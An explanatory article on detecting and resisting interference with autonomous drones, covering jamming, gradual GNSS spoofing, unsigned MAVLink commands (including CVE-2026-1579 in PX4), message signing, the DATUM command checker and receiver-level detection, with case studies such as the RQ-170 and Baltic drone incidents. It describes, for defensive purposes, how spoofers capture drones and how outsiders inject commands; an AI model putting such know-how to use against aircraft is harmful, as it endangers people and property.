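# Detecting interference with an autonomous drone and keeping it safe when its control is contested

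## How a drone navigates and takes orders, and how outsiders interfere

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose onboard computer flies a planned route while a person on the ground watches and can step in. Companies use these drones to deliver medicine, inspect power lines and survey fields, and armies use larger ones to attack targets hundreds of kilometres away. Nearly all of them depend on radio to receive orders, send status reports and work out their position from satellite signals. Someone with a transmitter in range can try to disrupt any of these signals. With no pilot on board to notice, the drone has to detect the interference from its own instruments and then keep flying safely on the ones that still work.

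Most radio interference is either jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot pick it up, and the drone can usually detect the loss. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real, so the drone may have no sign that some of its information is wrong.

### One delivery flight

Before a drone carries vaccines from a depot to a clinic ten kilometres away, its operator draws the route on the ground station, the computer or handset used to monitor and command the drone. The route then travels over the command link, the radio or network connection that carries orders to the drone and status reports back. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical link frequency as 2.4 or 5.8 GHz. Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight may use the 4G or 5G phone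 network instead. Many drones receive their orders as MAVLink messages, a format shared by a wide range of ground stations and drones.

The messages go to the autopilot, the onboard computer and software that stabilise the drone and fly its route. PX4 and ArduPilot are the main open-source autopilots. The autopilot stores the route, a geofence and a set of failsafes. A geofence is a boundary that triggers an action when the drone crosses it, and a failsafe is an action, such as hovering or landing, that the autopilot takes automatically when a fault condition is met. A delivery drone often also carries a more powerful mission computer, which runs the camera software, looks for a clear landing spot and sends requests to the autopilot. If a picture fools the mission computer, the request it sends to the autopilot still looks ordinary.

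In flight, the drone's satellite receiver uses signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, Galileo and BeiDou, to calculate position and velocity several times a second. The inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second. A barometer gives height and a magnetic compass gives heading. The navigation filter combines all these readings into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude (how the aircraft is tilted and pointed). The autopilot compares that estimate with the route and sets the speed of each motor to correct any difference. If a gust pushes the drone two metres north, the estimate moves north, the motors tilt the aircraft, and it flies back south.

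The autopilot controls the drone using its estimated position, not its true position, so anyone who shifts the estimate can move the drone in the opposite direction. If the drone is hovering and a false signal shifts its estimated position five metres east, the autopilot flies it five metres west. The estimate then shows the drone where it should be.

The same error also affects the drone's safeguards. Sharifi and colleagues note that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside the geofence and return home. A geofence that checks a false position will not trigger at the real boundary, and a drone returning home on false coordinates will fly to the wrong place.

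### Predict, compare, correct

No single sensor is enough to navigate the route. Inertial sensors are fast and need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high puts the position off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. Satellite positions do not drift in this way, but they come less often and each is off by a metre or more. The navigation filter, usually an extended Kalman filter, repeatedly combines the two throughout the flight, using each to limit the other's errors.

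The filter first uses its last estimate and the latest inertial readings to predict where the drone is now. For example, if the drone is flying east at 15 metres per second and the receiver delivers five positions a second, the filter predicts that each new position will be three metres east of the one before.

The filter then compares its prediction with the receiver's reading. It predicted a position 3 metres further east, and the receiver gives one 3.8 metres further east. The difference, 0.8 metres, is called the innovation. A small innovation is normal because both the prediction and the reading contain some error.

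The filter then corrects its estimate by moving it part of the way towards the reading. How far it moves depends on the estimated uncertainty of both the prediction and the reading. With a recent prediction of low uncertainty and a noisy receiver, the estimate might move 0.2 metres. If the receiver had reported a position 60 metres away, the innovation would have exceeded the gate, the limit beyond which the filter rejects a reading, and the filter would have continued with its prediction.

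Two features of this cycle explain much of what interference can do. The gate stops jumps but lets small errors through, so a false position that moves slowly enough can pull the estimate along with it. The filter's uncertainty also grows while it works without satellite positions. In a common design, the gate widens as the uncertainty grows, so after a long outage it accepts a reading it would have rejected a minute earlier, and the filter gives that reading a lot of weight.

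Navigation is therefore vulnerable when the satellite signal returns. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chang and colleagues that sent false signals at such moments, for example when the target leaves a tunnel and needs a satellite position to correct its course. The success rate of the deception rose from under 40 per cent to about 75 per cent.

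### Four ways in

**False commands.** An outsider who can get the autopilot to accept a message does not need to deceive the sensors. Sharifi and colleagues point out that both versions of MAVLink send messages in plain text. The newer version offers optional message signing, which lets the drone check who sent an order, but few operators have adopted it. Other links can be weak too. Rodday and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found a drone whose Wi-Fi link used an encryption scheme already known to be easy to break, and showed that an attacker could inject control commands through it. During a drone-swarm competition, testers compromised two unencrypted consumer models, the Tello and the Parrot Bebop 2.

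**Blocked links.** Jamming can cut the command link, the satellite signals or both. Command links at 2.4 and 5 GHz share their frequencies with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices, and Sharifi and colleagues report that even moderate interference can cause so much message loss that the link fails. The drone may then hover, fly home or land, depending on its failsafe settings. Flying home normally requires a satellite position, so a blocked command link combined with false satellite signals is worse than either one alone.

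**False satellite signals.** Here the drone goes on receiving orders and goes on obeying them, but from the wrong place.

**Deceived cameras and motion sensors.** Many drones use a downward camera to hold still near the ground and a forward camera to avoid obstacles. Misleading light or patterns can make these cameras detect motion or objects that do not exist. Strong sound at particular pitches can also make some small gyroscopes report rotation while the drone is level. The attacker generally has to be close by or prepare the scene in advance.

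The list omits the outside services that a delivery drone may consult for weather, terrain and traffic. Sharifi and colleagues treat tampered data from these services as a separate threat, because the data enter route planning without passing through the drone's radios or sensors.

### Why weak signals lose

Navigation satellites orbit more than 20,000 kilometres away. Zeng and colleagues put the power of the satellites' signals at the antenna as low as −160 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), or 10⁻¹⁶ watts. This is well below the noise produced by the receiver's electronics. The receiver can find the signal only because each satellite transmits a known, repeating code. The receiver lines up a copy of the code with what it receives and adds up the matches over time, so the code accumulates while the noise averages out.

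A transmitter on the ground is much closer to the drone than a satellite is. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the same transmitter delivers about 400 million times as much power from one kilometre as from 20,000. Modest equipment is therefore enough to drown out the code with noise or to send a counterfeit stronger than the original. Because the civil codes are public, a receiver can find little in the signal itself to distinguish the two. Spoofers can also replay genuine signals with a delay, and according to Zeng and colleagues, a variant of this method can work even against encrypted military signals.

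As jamming grows stronger, a drone's satellite receiver usually loses one satellite after another, and its positions scatter more widely before they stop. Zeng and colleagues cite measurements by Borio and colleagues in which a commercial receiver under heavy jamming still produced a valid position 14 to 16 per cent of the time. A jammed drone's navigation filter may therefore get an occasional poor fix, which can be harder to handle than none.

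Spoofing can be abrupt or gradual. In abrupt spoofing, a strong false signal makes the receiver lose the real signals and lock onto the false one. The reported position, velocity or clock time usually jumps, and a filter with a sensible gate has a fair chance of rejecting the jump. In gradual spoofing, the false signal starts out aligned with the real ones, so the receiver switches to it without a break. The false signal then drifts away slowly enough that each new position differs from the filter's prediction by no more than ordinary noise would explain.

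A gradual attack can still build up a large error quickly. Zeng and colleagues report vehicle tests by Geng and colleagues in which a covert attack built up 157 metres of error in 100 seconds. In a slower attack, Gao and colleagues turned a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees over 670 seconds without setting off an alarm. A drone that held that heading error would drift about 20 metres off course for every kilometre flown, enough to put a delivery on the wrong roof.

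### What each route looks like from the drone

Each of these disturbances has to be inferred from its effects. The table lists what a drone typically does under each one, what the logs are likely to contain afterwards, and which everyday problem has much the same effects.

| Interference | What the drone does | Trace it leaves | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| False command | Changes route, flight mode or destination smoothly, with healthy sensors | An order in the drone's log that is missing from the ground station's log | A slip by the operator; a second authorised ground station |
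| Blocked command link | Hovers, returns, lands or continues, as its failsafe settings dictate | Missing messages; a higher noise level on the channel | Distance, terrain, crowded Wi-Fi, a damaged antenna |
| Jammed satellite signals | Stays level but drifts, often with the wind | Many satellites weaken together; positions scatter, then stop | Urban signal loss between tall buildings; a faulty receiver or loose antenna cable |
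| Abrupt satellite spoofing | Lunges or turns away, or rejects the position and flies without it | A jump in position, velocity or clock time; a large innovation | Signals that bounce off buildings; a receiver that restarts or fails |
| Gradual satellite spoofing | Leaves the route slowly while its status reports show it on course | Small innovations that keep leaning the same way; growing disagreement with camera or compass | Steady wind, compass error, slow drift in the inertial sensors |
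| Deceived camera | Slides while hovering, dodges nothing, or lands in the wrong spot | Camera motion that the inertial sensors do not confirm | Water, glare, fog, moving shadows |
| Deceived motion sensor | Shakes, tilts or falls | Rotation or vibration that a second sensor does not show | A chipped propeller, a loose sensor mount |

The last column shows why detection is hard. It is hardest in cities, where buildings both block satellites and reflect their signals. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) warn in *Drone Hack* that a receiver can have trouble telling these reflections from spoofing, especially when it is moving, as a drone's nearly always is. A compass error can also look like spoofing. The drone's true heading differs by a few degrees from its filter's estimate, so it veers off when it accelerates, and the innovations are consistently biased in one direction, much as they would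 be under gradual spoofing.

Context can help tell some of these pairs apart. A faulty receiver stays faulty wherever the drone goes, while a jammer affects every receiver in the area and its effect fades as the drone leaves. Buildings tend to block satellites low in the sky on one side, while a jammer weakens the signals from all of them. A single drone on its first flight down a street has none of this context, so it may only be able to suspect interference.

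### Iran and the RQ-170

The best-known story of a captured drone is also among the least certain. In early December 2011, Iran obtained a largely undamaged RQ-170 Sentinel, a surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying near the Afghan-Iranian border. An Iranian engineer later said, in an account that Shepard and colleagues relate, that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links, which made it switch to an automatic mode that used GPS to fly home. By this account, Iran then supplied false coordinates, so the drone landed in Iran as though at its base in Afghanistan.

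The steps fit together and each has a counterpart in the table above, which makes the story possible but doesn't prove it. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable because the aircraft should have been navigating on encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some experts have suggested that if Iran jammed the military signals as well, the drone might have fallen back on the open civil ones. Whether it would have done so depends on how its designers had programmed it, which is not publicly known. American aeronautical engineers also object that the RQ-170 took its course mainly from inertial navigation and not from GPS at all.

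American officials admitted that they had lost control of the aircraft, and one told The Washington Post that nothing indicated hostile fire. One analyst argued that the nearly intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure, but that reasoning leaves a glitch in the control system as likely as an attack. A flight log or a recording of the signals would settle the matter, but neither is public, so the spoofing claim remains unproven.

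### The Texas demonstration

The Iranian story did raise a better question, which was how hard it would be to do this to a drone that navigates on civil GPS. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, tested this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Their target was the university's Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long that weighed about ten pounds. It was unmodified, and its navigation filter combined GPS with inertial sensors, a compass and an altimeter.

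The drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the team transmitted from a hilltop some 620 metres away. The University of Texas at Austin's website announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), gives the distance as about a kilometre. The counterfeit signals were initially synchronized with the real ones and took over the receiver immediately. When the team introduced a false motion, the filter's estimate moved away from the hover point, and the control loop described earlier flew the drone the other way to compensate.

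In the test, the Hornet Mini ignored the height that GPS reported and relied on its altimeter, but its filter still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height before comparing it with the altimeter. When the team supplied a false upward speed, the predicted height rose, and the drone descended sharply to correct a climb that hadn't happened. So to find out whether a drone depends on GPS, a designer has to examine the filter's prediction step as well as the readings it checks.

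This is strong evidence of a limited capability. The team tested an unmodified aircraft and published how the drone's own filter went wrong, but the drone was hovering at a spot they knew, and a safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control. Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control in three dimensions. They explain that taking over the receiver breaks the autopilot's control loop, so the spoofer has to steer and must know the drone's true position to within metres in real time. They therefore consider it difficult to fly a drone precisely this way, though easy to crash one.

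The laboratory returned to the subject in 2014, when Kerns and colleagues published *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its position and velocity. They distinguish overt capture from covert capture, in which the spoofer tries to evade the checks in the receiver and the filter. In a field test, they gained rudimentary control of a small helicopter, and the test ended in a crash.

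### Ukrainian drones over NATO territory

In 2026, Ukraine was sending long-range drones against Russian ports on the Baltic Sea, and some strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026), in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, record a crash in Lithuania on 23 March and two more on 25 March, one in Latvia and one on the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. They name Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and the next day a drone alert sent members of Lithuania's parliament into shelters.

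By then some officials were alleging intent. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania said Russia was using spoofing to steer Ukrainian drones into allied airspace. Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. ERR's *The Telegraph*, an Estonian summary of that British newspaper's article, describes the alleged method. Russia first jams the drone's receiver and then, while the receiver is searching for a signal, sends it a false one that places the drone much deeper inside Russia than it is. The drone turns west to correct the error.

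Other accounts from the same weeks were more cautious. Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) quotes a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry who said that Kyiv had intelligence of deliberate redirection. An adviser to Lithuania's president said only that it was possible, and a Ukrainian military source said that an investigation into how Russia was diverting the drones was still under way. A senior Swedish military source said that part of the problem was that Ukraine was deliberately flying its drones close to the Baltic border, because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If it were true, a small navigation error would be enough to carry a drone across the border.

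*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an undated commentary from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, argues that claims of systematic takeover are likely exaggerated and that navigation errors caused by disruption are more plausible in most cases. It notes that only a few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

The findings since May mostly favour the cautious reading. Jauns.lv's *Сбитый в Балвском крае дрон оказался украинским* reports that Latvia's armed forces identified a drone that allied jets shot down on 14 August as Ukrainian and said Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted it. The clearest result came on 9 September from Finland, where police and border guards had investigated four Ukrainian drones, all carrying explosives, that came down in March and April. They concluded that strong jamming of satellite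 navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*.

The part wind played is easy to underestimate. Without satellite positions, a drone that holds its heading and airspeed drifts with the wind, and a crosswind of ten metres per second carries it 18 kilometres off course in half an hour. From the ground in Finland, a drone that has drifted there looks the same as one that somebody sent.

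Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case in October. ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that too little of the drone survived the explosion to establish even its origin, and that the security service found no sign of a deliberate act against Estonia. The incursions continued, and Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, count at least four more drones in Baltic airspace in the night before 11 November.

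There is good evidence that Russian interference has diverted Ukrainian drones, including an official investigation in the Finnish cases. Spoofing plausibly contributed to some of the other incidents, since a false position broadcast over a wide area could push many drones roughly westward without anyone tracking each one. Some governments make the much stronger claim that particular drones were steered to chosen places. According to the Texas team, this would require knowing a drone's true position in real time, and those governments have published no flight logs or signal recordings to support the claim.

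## Checking that a command comes from the operator

To steer a drone with false satellite signals, an outsider has to know where the drone really is. Sending it a command is far simpler if the autopilot obeys any correctly formatted message. An unsigned MAVLink message contains nothing to show whether a "land" command came from the operator or a stranger. Message signing solves this by having the ground station attach to each message a code that only a holder of the secret key could have computed.

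### How a signature works

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes a method in which the operator creates a 32-byte secret key before the flight and copies it to the drone and the ground station over a secure connection such as a USB cable. Each side then adds 13 bytes to the end of every message it sends.

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link identifier | 1 byte | A number for the channel, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
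| Timestamp | 6 bytes | Time since 1 January 2015, in steps of 10 microseconds |
| Signature | 6 bytes (48 bits) | A shortened hash of the message, the key and the two fields above |

A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed number of bits, and the smallest change to the input gives a completely different result. MAVLink uses one called SHA-256 and keeps only the beginning of its output:

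signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + checksum + link identifier + timestamp)

The plus signs mean that the sender joins the pieces end to end. The sender uses the key in the calculation but never sends it over the radio. An eavesdropper can therefore read the message and its signature but cannot work out the signature for a different message.

The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the two signatures differ. It also discards a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same stream, or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. A stream is the set of messages from one component of one system over one link. The receiver tracks each stream separately because a command sent over a slow telemetry radio can arrive after a later one sent over Wi-Fi.

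### Replayed and delayed orders

Suppose the depot sends "land" at 12:00:00, and an outsider records it and retransmits it forty seconds later. The signature is genuine and the message is less than a minute old, but the drone drops it because the ground station has sent newer messages since, the last of them at 12:00:39. If the outsider changes the timestamp, the signature no longer matches. The one-minute limit applies when the drone has not yet received anything on a stream and has no earlier timestamp to compare. MAVLink's *C 消息签名 (mavgen)* (a partly Chinese guide for programmers) specifies that a drone with several links must keep these timestamps in one shared place. Otherwise, a recording from one link could be accepted on another.

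These rules stop the drone from carrying out the same order twice, but they do not guarantee that an order is recent. If interference blocks the original and nothing newer gets through, a copy delivered 50 seconds late passes every check. This delay hardly matters for most orders, but it could for "move left now", so a designer may want a much shorter limit for time-sensitive orders.

The checks also depend on the drone's clock staying correct after a restart. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that PX4 saves it when someone sets a key and at an orderly shutdown, but that most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time is then usually still from the day the operator set the key. Unless something else corrects the clock, the restarted drone would treat a recording from last week's flight as new.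 The first genuine signed message moves the clock forward so that the drone can reject such recordings, which is a good reason to connect the ground station before the drone is anywhere an outsider can reach it.

A drone without its own battery-backed clock may take the time from GPS, so satellite spoofing can also disrupt the command link. If a false signal set the clock a day ahead, the operator's orders would all appear more than a minute old and the drone would reject them. Under MAVLink's rules, a ground station that receives a validly signed status report with a later timestamp moves its own clock forward to match, which corrects the mismatch as long as status reports are getting through.

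### Guessing a signature or a key

A 48-bit signature has 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion. At 1,000 guesses a second, an outsider would need about 8,900 years to try them all for one forged message, and on average would find the right one halfway through. During a 30-minute flight, the outsider could make 1.8 million guesses, with about a one in 156 million chance of guessing correctly. Guessing is slow because the outsider has to send each guess to the drone over the radio link.

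An attacker can try to guess the key without contacting the drone. MAVLink allows the operator to make a key by hashing a typed phrase. Anyone who has recorded one signed message can then test likely phrases on their own computer, as fast as it can run, until one reproduces the signature. A key of 32 random bytes rules this out. MAVLink's guidance also recommends removing signatures and key-setting messages from flight logs, which owners often share when they ask for help with a fault.

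A failed signature is weak evidence of interference. MAVLink's documentation lists bad configuration, transport failure and protocol failure as possible causes, along with hostile manipulation. A message randomly corrupted in transmission will usually fail the ordinary checksum first, so one with a good checksum and a bad signature probably comes from a forger or from a colleague's ground station with the wrong key. The drone should log the failure and alert the operator, but it should not hover or land in response, because anyone could then bring it down by sending invalid messages.

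### CVE-2026-1579

None of this helps if signing is off, and in PX4 it is off until someone sets a key. This default was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-1579 on 31 March 2026, after Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation reported it to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The CVE Program's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the standard scale and 9.3 on version 4.0.

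When message signing is off, PX4 accepts any message from anyone who can reach its MAVLink connection, including messages that open a command line on the drone's operating system. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* adds that such a person can replace the route, change any flight setting, delete files, stop the motors or end the flight. These are all normal functions of a ground station, and without a key the autopilot cannot restrict them to the operator's station.

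The score reflects how much damage someone with access could do and how little skill it would take, not how often this happens. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) reports no known public exploitation. It lists only one affected version, a simulator build of PX4 1.16.0, but PX4's guide describes unsigned messages as the general default, so the problem extends beyond that version. Operators who wait for a software update will remain exposed, because the fix is to change a setting.

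PX4 leaves message signing off by default to make development and testing easy. Turning it on can cut off an older camera or ground station, because the MAVLink specification requires software that does not support signing to drop signed messages. An owner who loses the key must delete the key file from the drone's memory card or reinstall the software through a debug port. PX4 provides no way to recover by radio because an outsider could use it too.

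CISA recommends keeping drones and their control systems off the public internet, behind firewalls, and using a virtual private network (VPN) for remote access, though it notes that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. PX4 recommends signing MAVLink messages on every link other than USB, but its current software enforces signing on USB as well once a key is in place. Instead of signing, PX4 also accepts a radio or VPN with authenticated encryption, which protects all the traffic on the link and not just the MAVLink messages.

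Until a drone has a key, PX4 accepts the first one anyone sends, so an outsider who sends a key before the owner does can lock the owner out. The operator should therefore set the key over a cable before the drone uses an open link, and then check that the drone rejects unsigned commands. Whoever builds or runs the drone is responsible for all of this. According to ArduPilot's security page, the command link is likewise the user's responsibility, and the autopilot's connections are trusted by default.

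How well the software implements signing is less certain than the arithmetic behind it. OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, describes the signing support in ArduPilot and PX4 as thoroughly tested. By PX4's own account, however, nobody has audited its implementation, though experts audited the protocol when it was drafted.

### What signing leaves open

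Signing does not help against jamming, because a jammed drone cannot receive its operator's messages. Signing also leaves the messages in plain text, so a listener can follow the drone's position and route. Encryption would prevent this kind of tracking, but it would not stop jamming.

Some messages also bypass the check. PX4 accepts unsigned heartbeats, which devices send regularly to show they are present, and unsigned reports from radios about the state of the link. It accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft only on a connection set up for a traffic receiver, because an outsider could otherwise report nonexistent aircraft for the drone to avoid. OWASP advises treating a heartbeat only as evidence that a device is present, never as permission to give orders. The failsafe for a lost link should be designed with the same caution, because if unsigned heartbeats can keep it from triggering,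 the drone may keep flying as though its operator were still connected.

A stolen key is a more serious problem. Every device that communicates with the drone, which can include a camera or the mission computer, holds the same key and can sign messages in another device's name. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the sender has the key, but it does not identify the sender. PX4 also does not allow the key to be changed while the motors are armed. This stops an intruder from changing it in flight, but it also stops an operator who discovers a theft in flight from replacing it. Giving each drone its own key at least limits the effect of a theft to one aircraft.

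A signature also doesn't help when malicious software or a disgruntled employee has compromised the ground station itself, because the orders then come from the right machine with the right key. In *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) traced how ArduPilot's code turns an incoming message into motor commands. They found that apparently legitimate messages can change the drone's destination, the limits on how far it may lean, and how strongly it corrects errors. One setting controls how often the main control loop runs, normally 400 times a second. Setting it too low makes the drone respond late, and setting it too high overloads the processor.

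For detection, the most worrying example from Konapalli and colleagues is an attacker who sends a command to raise the thresholds at which the navigation filter reports a fault. The attacker could then send false satellite signals with less risk of setting off an alarm. Konapalli and colleagues worked this out from the code and its equations and left measurement of the attacks to future work, so the routes they describe exist, but how far each would push a real drone is unknown. A sensible precaution is to refuse changes to safety settings in flight, even when the command has a valid signature, unless the operator confirms them in some other way.

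### Checking what an order would do

Another safeguard is to check whether a command makes sense when it arrives. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker called DATUM, which sits between the ground station and the autopilot and compares each message with written rules about the order of messages and the values in them.

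One rule covers the upload of a route:

1. The ground station announces how many items it will send, say 25.
2. The drone asks for item 0, and the ground station must answer with item 0.
3. The drone asks for item 1, and so on, with a counter going up by one each time.
4. The upload succeeds only when the counter reaches 25. Anything else ends in an error.

This needs to be enforced even when no attacker is involved. Amorim and colleagues cite a software fault in which an ArduPilot drone accepted fewer items than the ground station had announced. Waypoints from an earlier failed upload were still in its memory, and halfway through the flight it began to follow the old route.

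A second rule covers the parachute. ArduPilot's documentation lists the conditions for opening it, but earlier work by Kim and colleagues found that the autopilot didn't enforce them and would open it during a climb. DATUM turns the conditions into a test:

open parachute only if (motors armed) and (not in a flip or acrobatic mode) and (not climbing) and (altitude above the set minimum)

A third rule deals with settings that are safe separately but dangerous together. PX4 lets the ground station set the maximum pitch rate, which is how fast the drone may tip forwards or backwards, up to 1,800 degrees per second, and the default is 220. Kim and colleagues found that when two related settings were high, setting it to 221 crashed the drone. Checking each value separately would miss this, so the rule has to take the other settings into account.

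Such rules are easy to get wrong. The formula in the first DATUM paper has the altitude condition backwards and would allow the parachute only at or below the minimum altitude. In the follow-up paper, the example formula for the pitch rate multiplies the related settings together. With fixed positive weights, the permitted rate then rises as those settings rise, although it should fall for safety. One of the settings is zero by default, which would make the permitted rate zero too. These formulas are illustrations, not finished flight software, but a wrong rule in a real drone could block the command that would have saved it. Each rule needs its own tests, including tests with commands it should allow.

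### What DATUM caught and what it cost

A checker is useless if an intruder can bypass it. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) therefore assumed a stronger opponent, who controls the ground station, can send validly authenticated orders and has broken into the drone's networking software. They separated that software from the autopilot using seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that programs in different compartments cannot interfere with each other. DATUM runs on the autopilot's side, so every order has to pass through it.

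The team then sent DATUM the messages for three attacks: an unsafe combination of pitch settings, a parachute order during a climb, and a route upload with the wrong number of items. DATUM identified all three, but this is a modest result because the team had written rules for exactly these attacks. The team did not test DATUM on unforeseen attacks or report how often it would stop a legitimate order.

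They measured the cost with simulated drones that processed between 5,000 and 10,000 messages on a 25-waypoint route.

| Set-up | Message delay, ArduPilot | Message delay, PX4 | Memory, ArduPilot | Memory, PX4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With separated software | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With separated software and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

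DATUM itself adds about 14 megabytes of memory use and about 0.25 milliseconds of delay, which is within the measurement uncertainty. Most of the overhead comes from separating the software, particularly on PX4, but even there a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers only about ten centimetres before the command arrives. Memory may be the tighter limit on a small aircraft. All these figures come from a desktop computer and could differ on a drone's processor.

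Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may hinder a skilled pilot, who might open the parachute outside its normal conditions to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. DATUM would block that command. Engineers can loosen the rules for experienced crews, but anyone who takes over the ground station would then have the same freedom.

A harmful order can still be valid in form. If a compromised ground station sends the vaccine drone to a different roof two streets away, the route has the right number of items and every setting is in range. A rule can catch this only if it includes details of the particular job, such as a list of approved landing sites that the operator loads before take-off and the ground station cannot change in flight. Software trained on normal traffic may also detect an unusual sequence of orders that no rule covers, though its results will be less certain.

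### Two ground stations, one drone

A second set of orders is sometimes legitimate, as when the depot flies the drone for most of the route and hands it over to the clinic for the landing. MAVLink's common message set has long included a message that a ground station can use to request or release control of a drone. The message carries a password of up to 25 characters, which may be sent as plain text. The drone can accept or refuse the request, and one standard reason for refusal is that someone else already has control. An eavesdropper can read a plain-text password, so the request needs a signed and preferably encrypted link.

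A newer MAVLink scheme makes the handover more explicit. On the delivery flight, it would go like this:

1. The clinic's ground station asks for control.
2. The autopilot refuses, because the depot has control and has not agreed to a takeover, and it tells the depot about the request.
3. The two operators speak by phone or radio. The depot then either releases the drone or gives permission for a takeover.
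4. The clinic asks again, and this time the autopilot accepts.
5. The autopilot broadcasts which ground station is now in control, and the other devices on board follow suit.

The phone call in step 3 is as important as the messages because it lets each operator confirm with the other that the handover is real. It also prevents a gap in which each thinks the other is flying the drone.

Some autopilots and ground stations do not support such a scheme. A reply in the PX4 forum thread *Multiple instances of QGC for a single drone* advises users who connect several ground stations to add their own access control. It suggests, for example, a main ground station that forwards the drone's messages to the others but does not pass their commands to the drone. This arrangement suits a flight with one pilot and several observers.

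If two stations both claim control, a sound default is for the drone to keep obeying the current one, refuse the other and report the conflict to both. Obeying the most recent command would let two stations pull the drone back and forth, and an intruder could take control just by continuing to send commands. The drone should not rely on the sender's identification number, because anyone holding a single shared key can use any number. To tell the depot from the clinic, it needs a separate key for each. The MAVLink specification allows separate keys, but its standard software libraries support only one key per link.

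If the current station goes silent, control should transfer automatically only to a station that the operator named before take-off and that has its own key. Letting any second station take over after, say, 30 seconds of silence would help in an ordinary radio failure, but an outsider with a stolen key could jam the current station, wait 30 seconds and take control. If the operator named no backup station, the drone should treat the silence as a lost link and follow its failsafe. Police or aviation authorities may also have a legal claim to control, and they too would need a credential that the drone can check.

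## Detecting jammed or false satellite signals at the receiver

Most civil satellite signals carry no digital signature like the one on a command, so the drone's receiver has to look for physical traces of another transmitter. It can do this at several stages between the antenna and the computed position, and a false signal that passes one stage may still be detected at the next.

### Received power

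The satellite signal passes through an amplifier, and the receiver adjusts the gain automatically to keep a steady level at the stage that digitizes the signal. In normal flight, almost all the power at that stage comes from the receiver's own noise. A jammer adds power, so the receiver lowers the gain. A jamming check compares the gain with its usual value and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. The check needs no extra hardware and very little computing if the receiver reports its gain.

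Careful spoofing barely changes the receiver's gain. According to Zeng and colleagues, a false signal that is 2 dB (about 1.6 times) stronger than the real one can already dominate the receiver. In a receiver with a 2 MHz bandwidth, the noise is about 80 times as strong as a single satellite signal. Eight false signals, each 2 dB above the real ones, would therefore raise the total power by only 16 per cent, or 0.6 dB. Temperature changes or the drone's own electronics can have as large an effect. Although a gain alarm is good evidence of strong interference, a steady gain is therefore only weak evidence that no interference is present.

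### Signal-to-noise ratio

Once the receiver has matched a satellite's code, it can measure how strong that signal is relative to the noise. It reports this carrier-to-noise-density ratio for each satellite in dB-Hz. A good antenna under open sky typically gives about 45 dB-Hz. Jamming lowers the ratio for all satellites at once. In one set of measurements that Zeng and colleagues cite, increasing the jamming power by 37 dB lowered the ratio by 15 dB.

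Spoofing often leaves the signal-to-noise ratio intact or raises it, because the added power carries codes that the receiver can match. The ratio is therefore more useful when read together with the receiver's gain. Jamming is likely if the gain and the signal-to-noise ratios both fall, while spoofing is more likely if only the gain changes. False signals from one transmitter also tend to strengthen and fade together as the drone tilts, whereas signals from real satellites vary separately because the satellites are spread over the sky.

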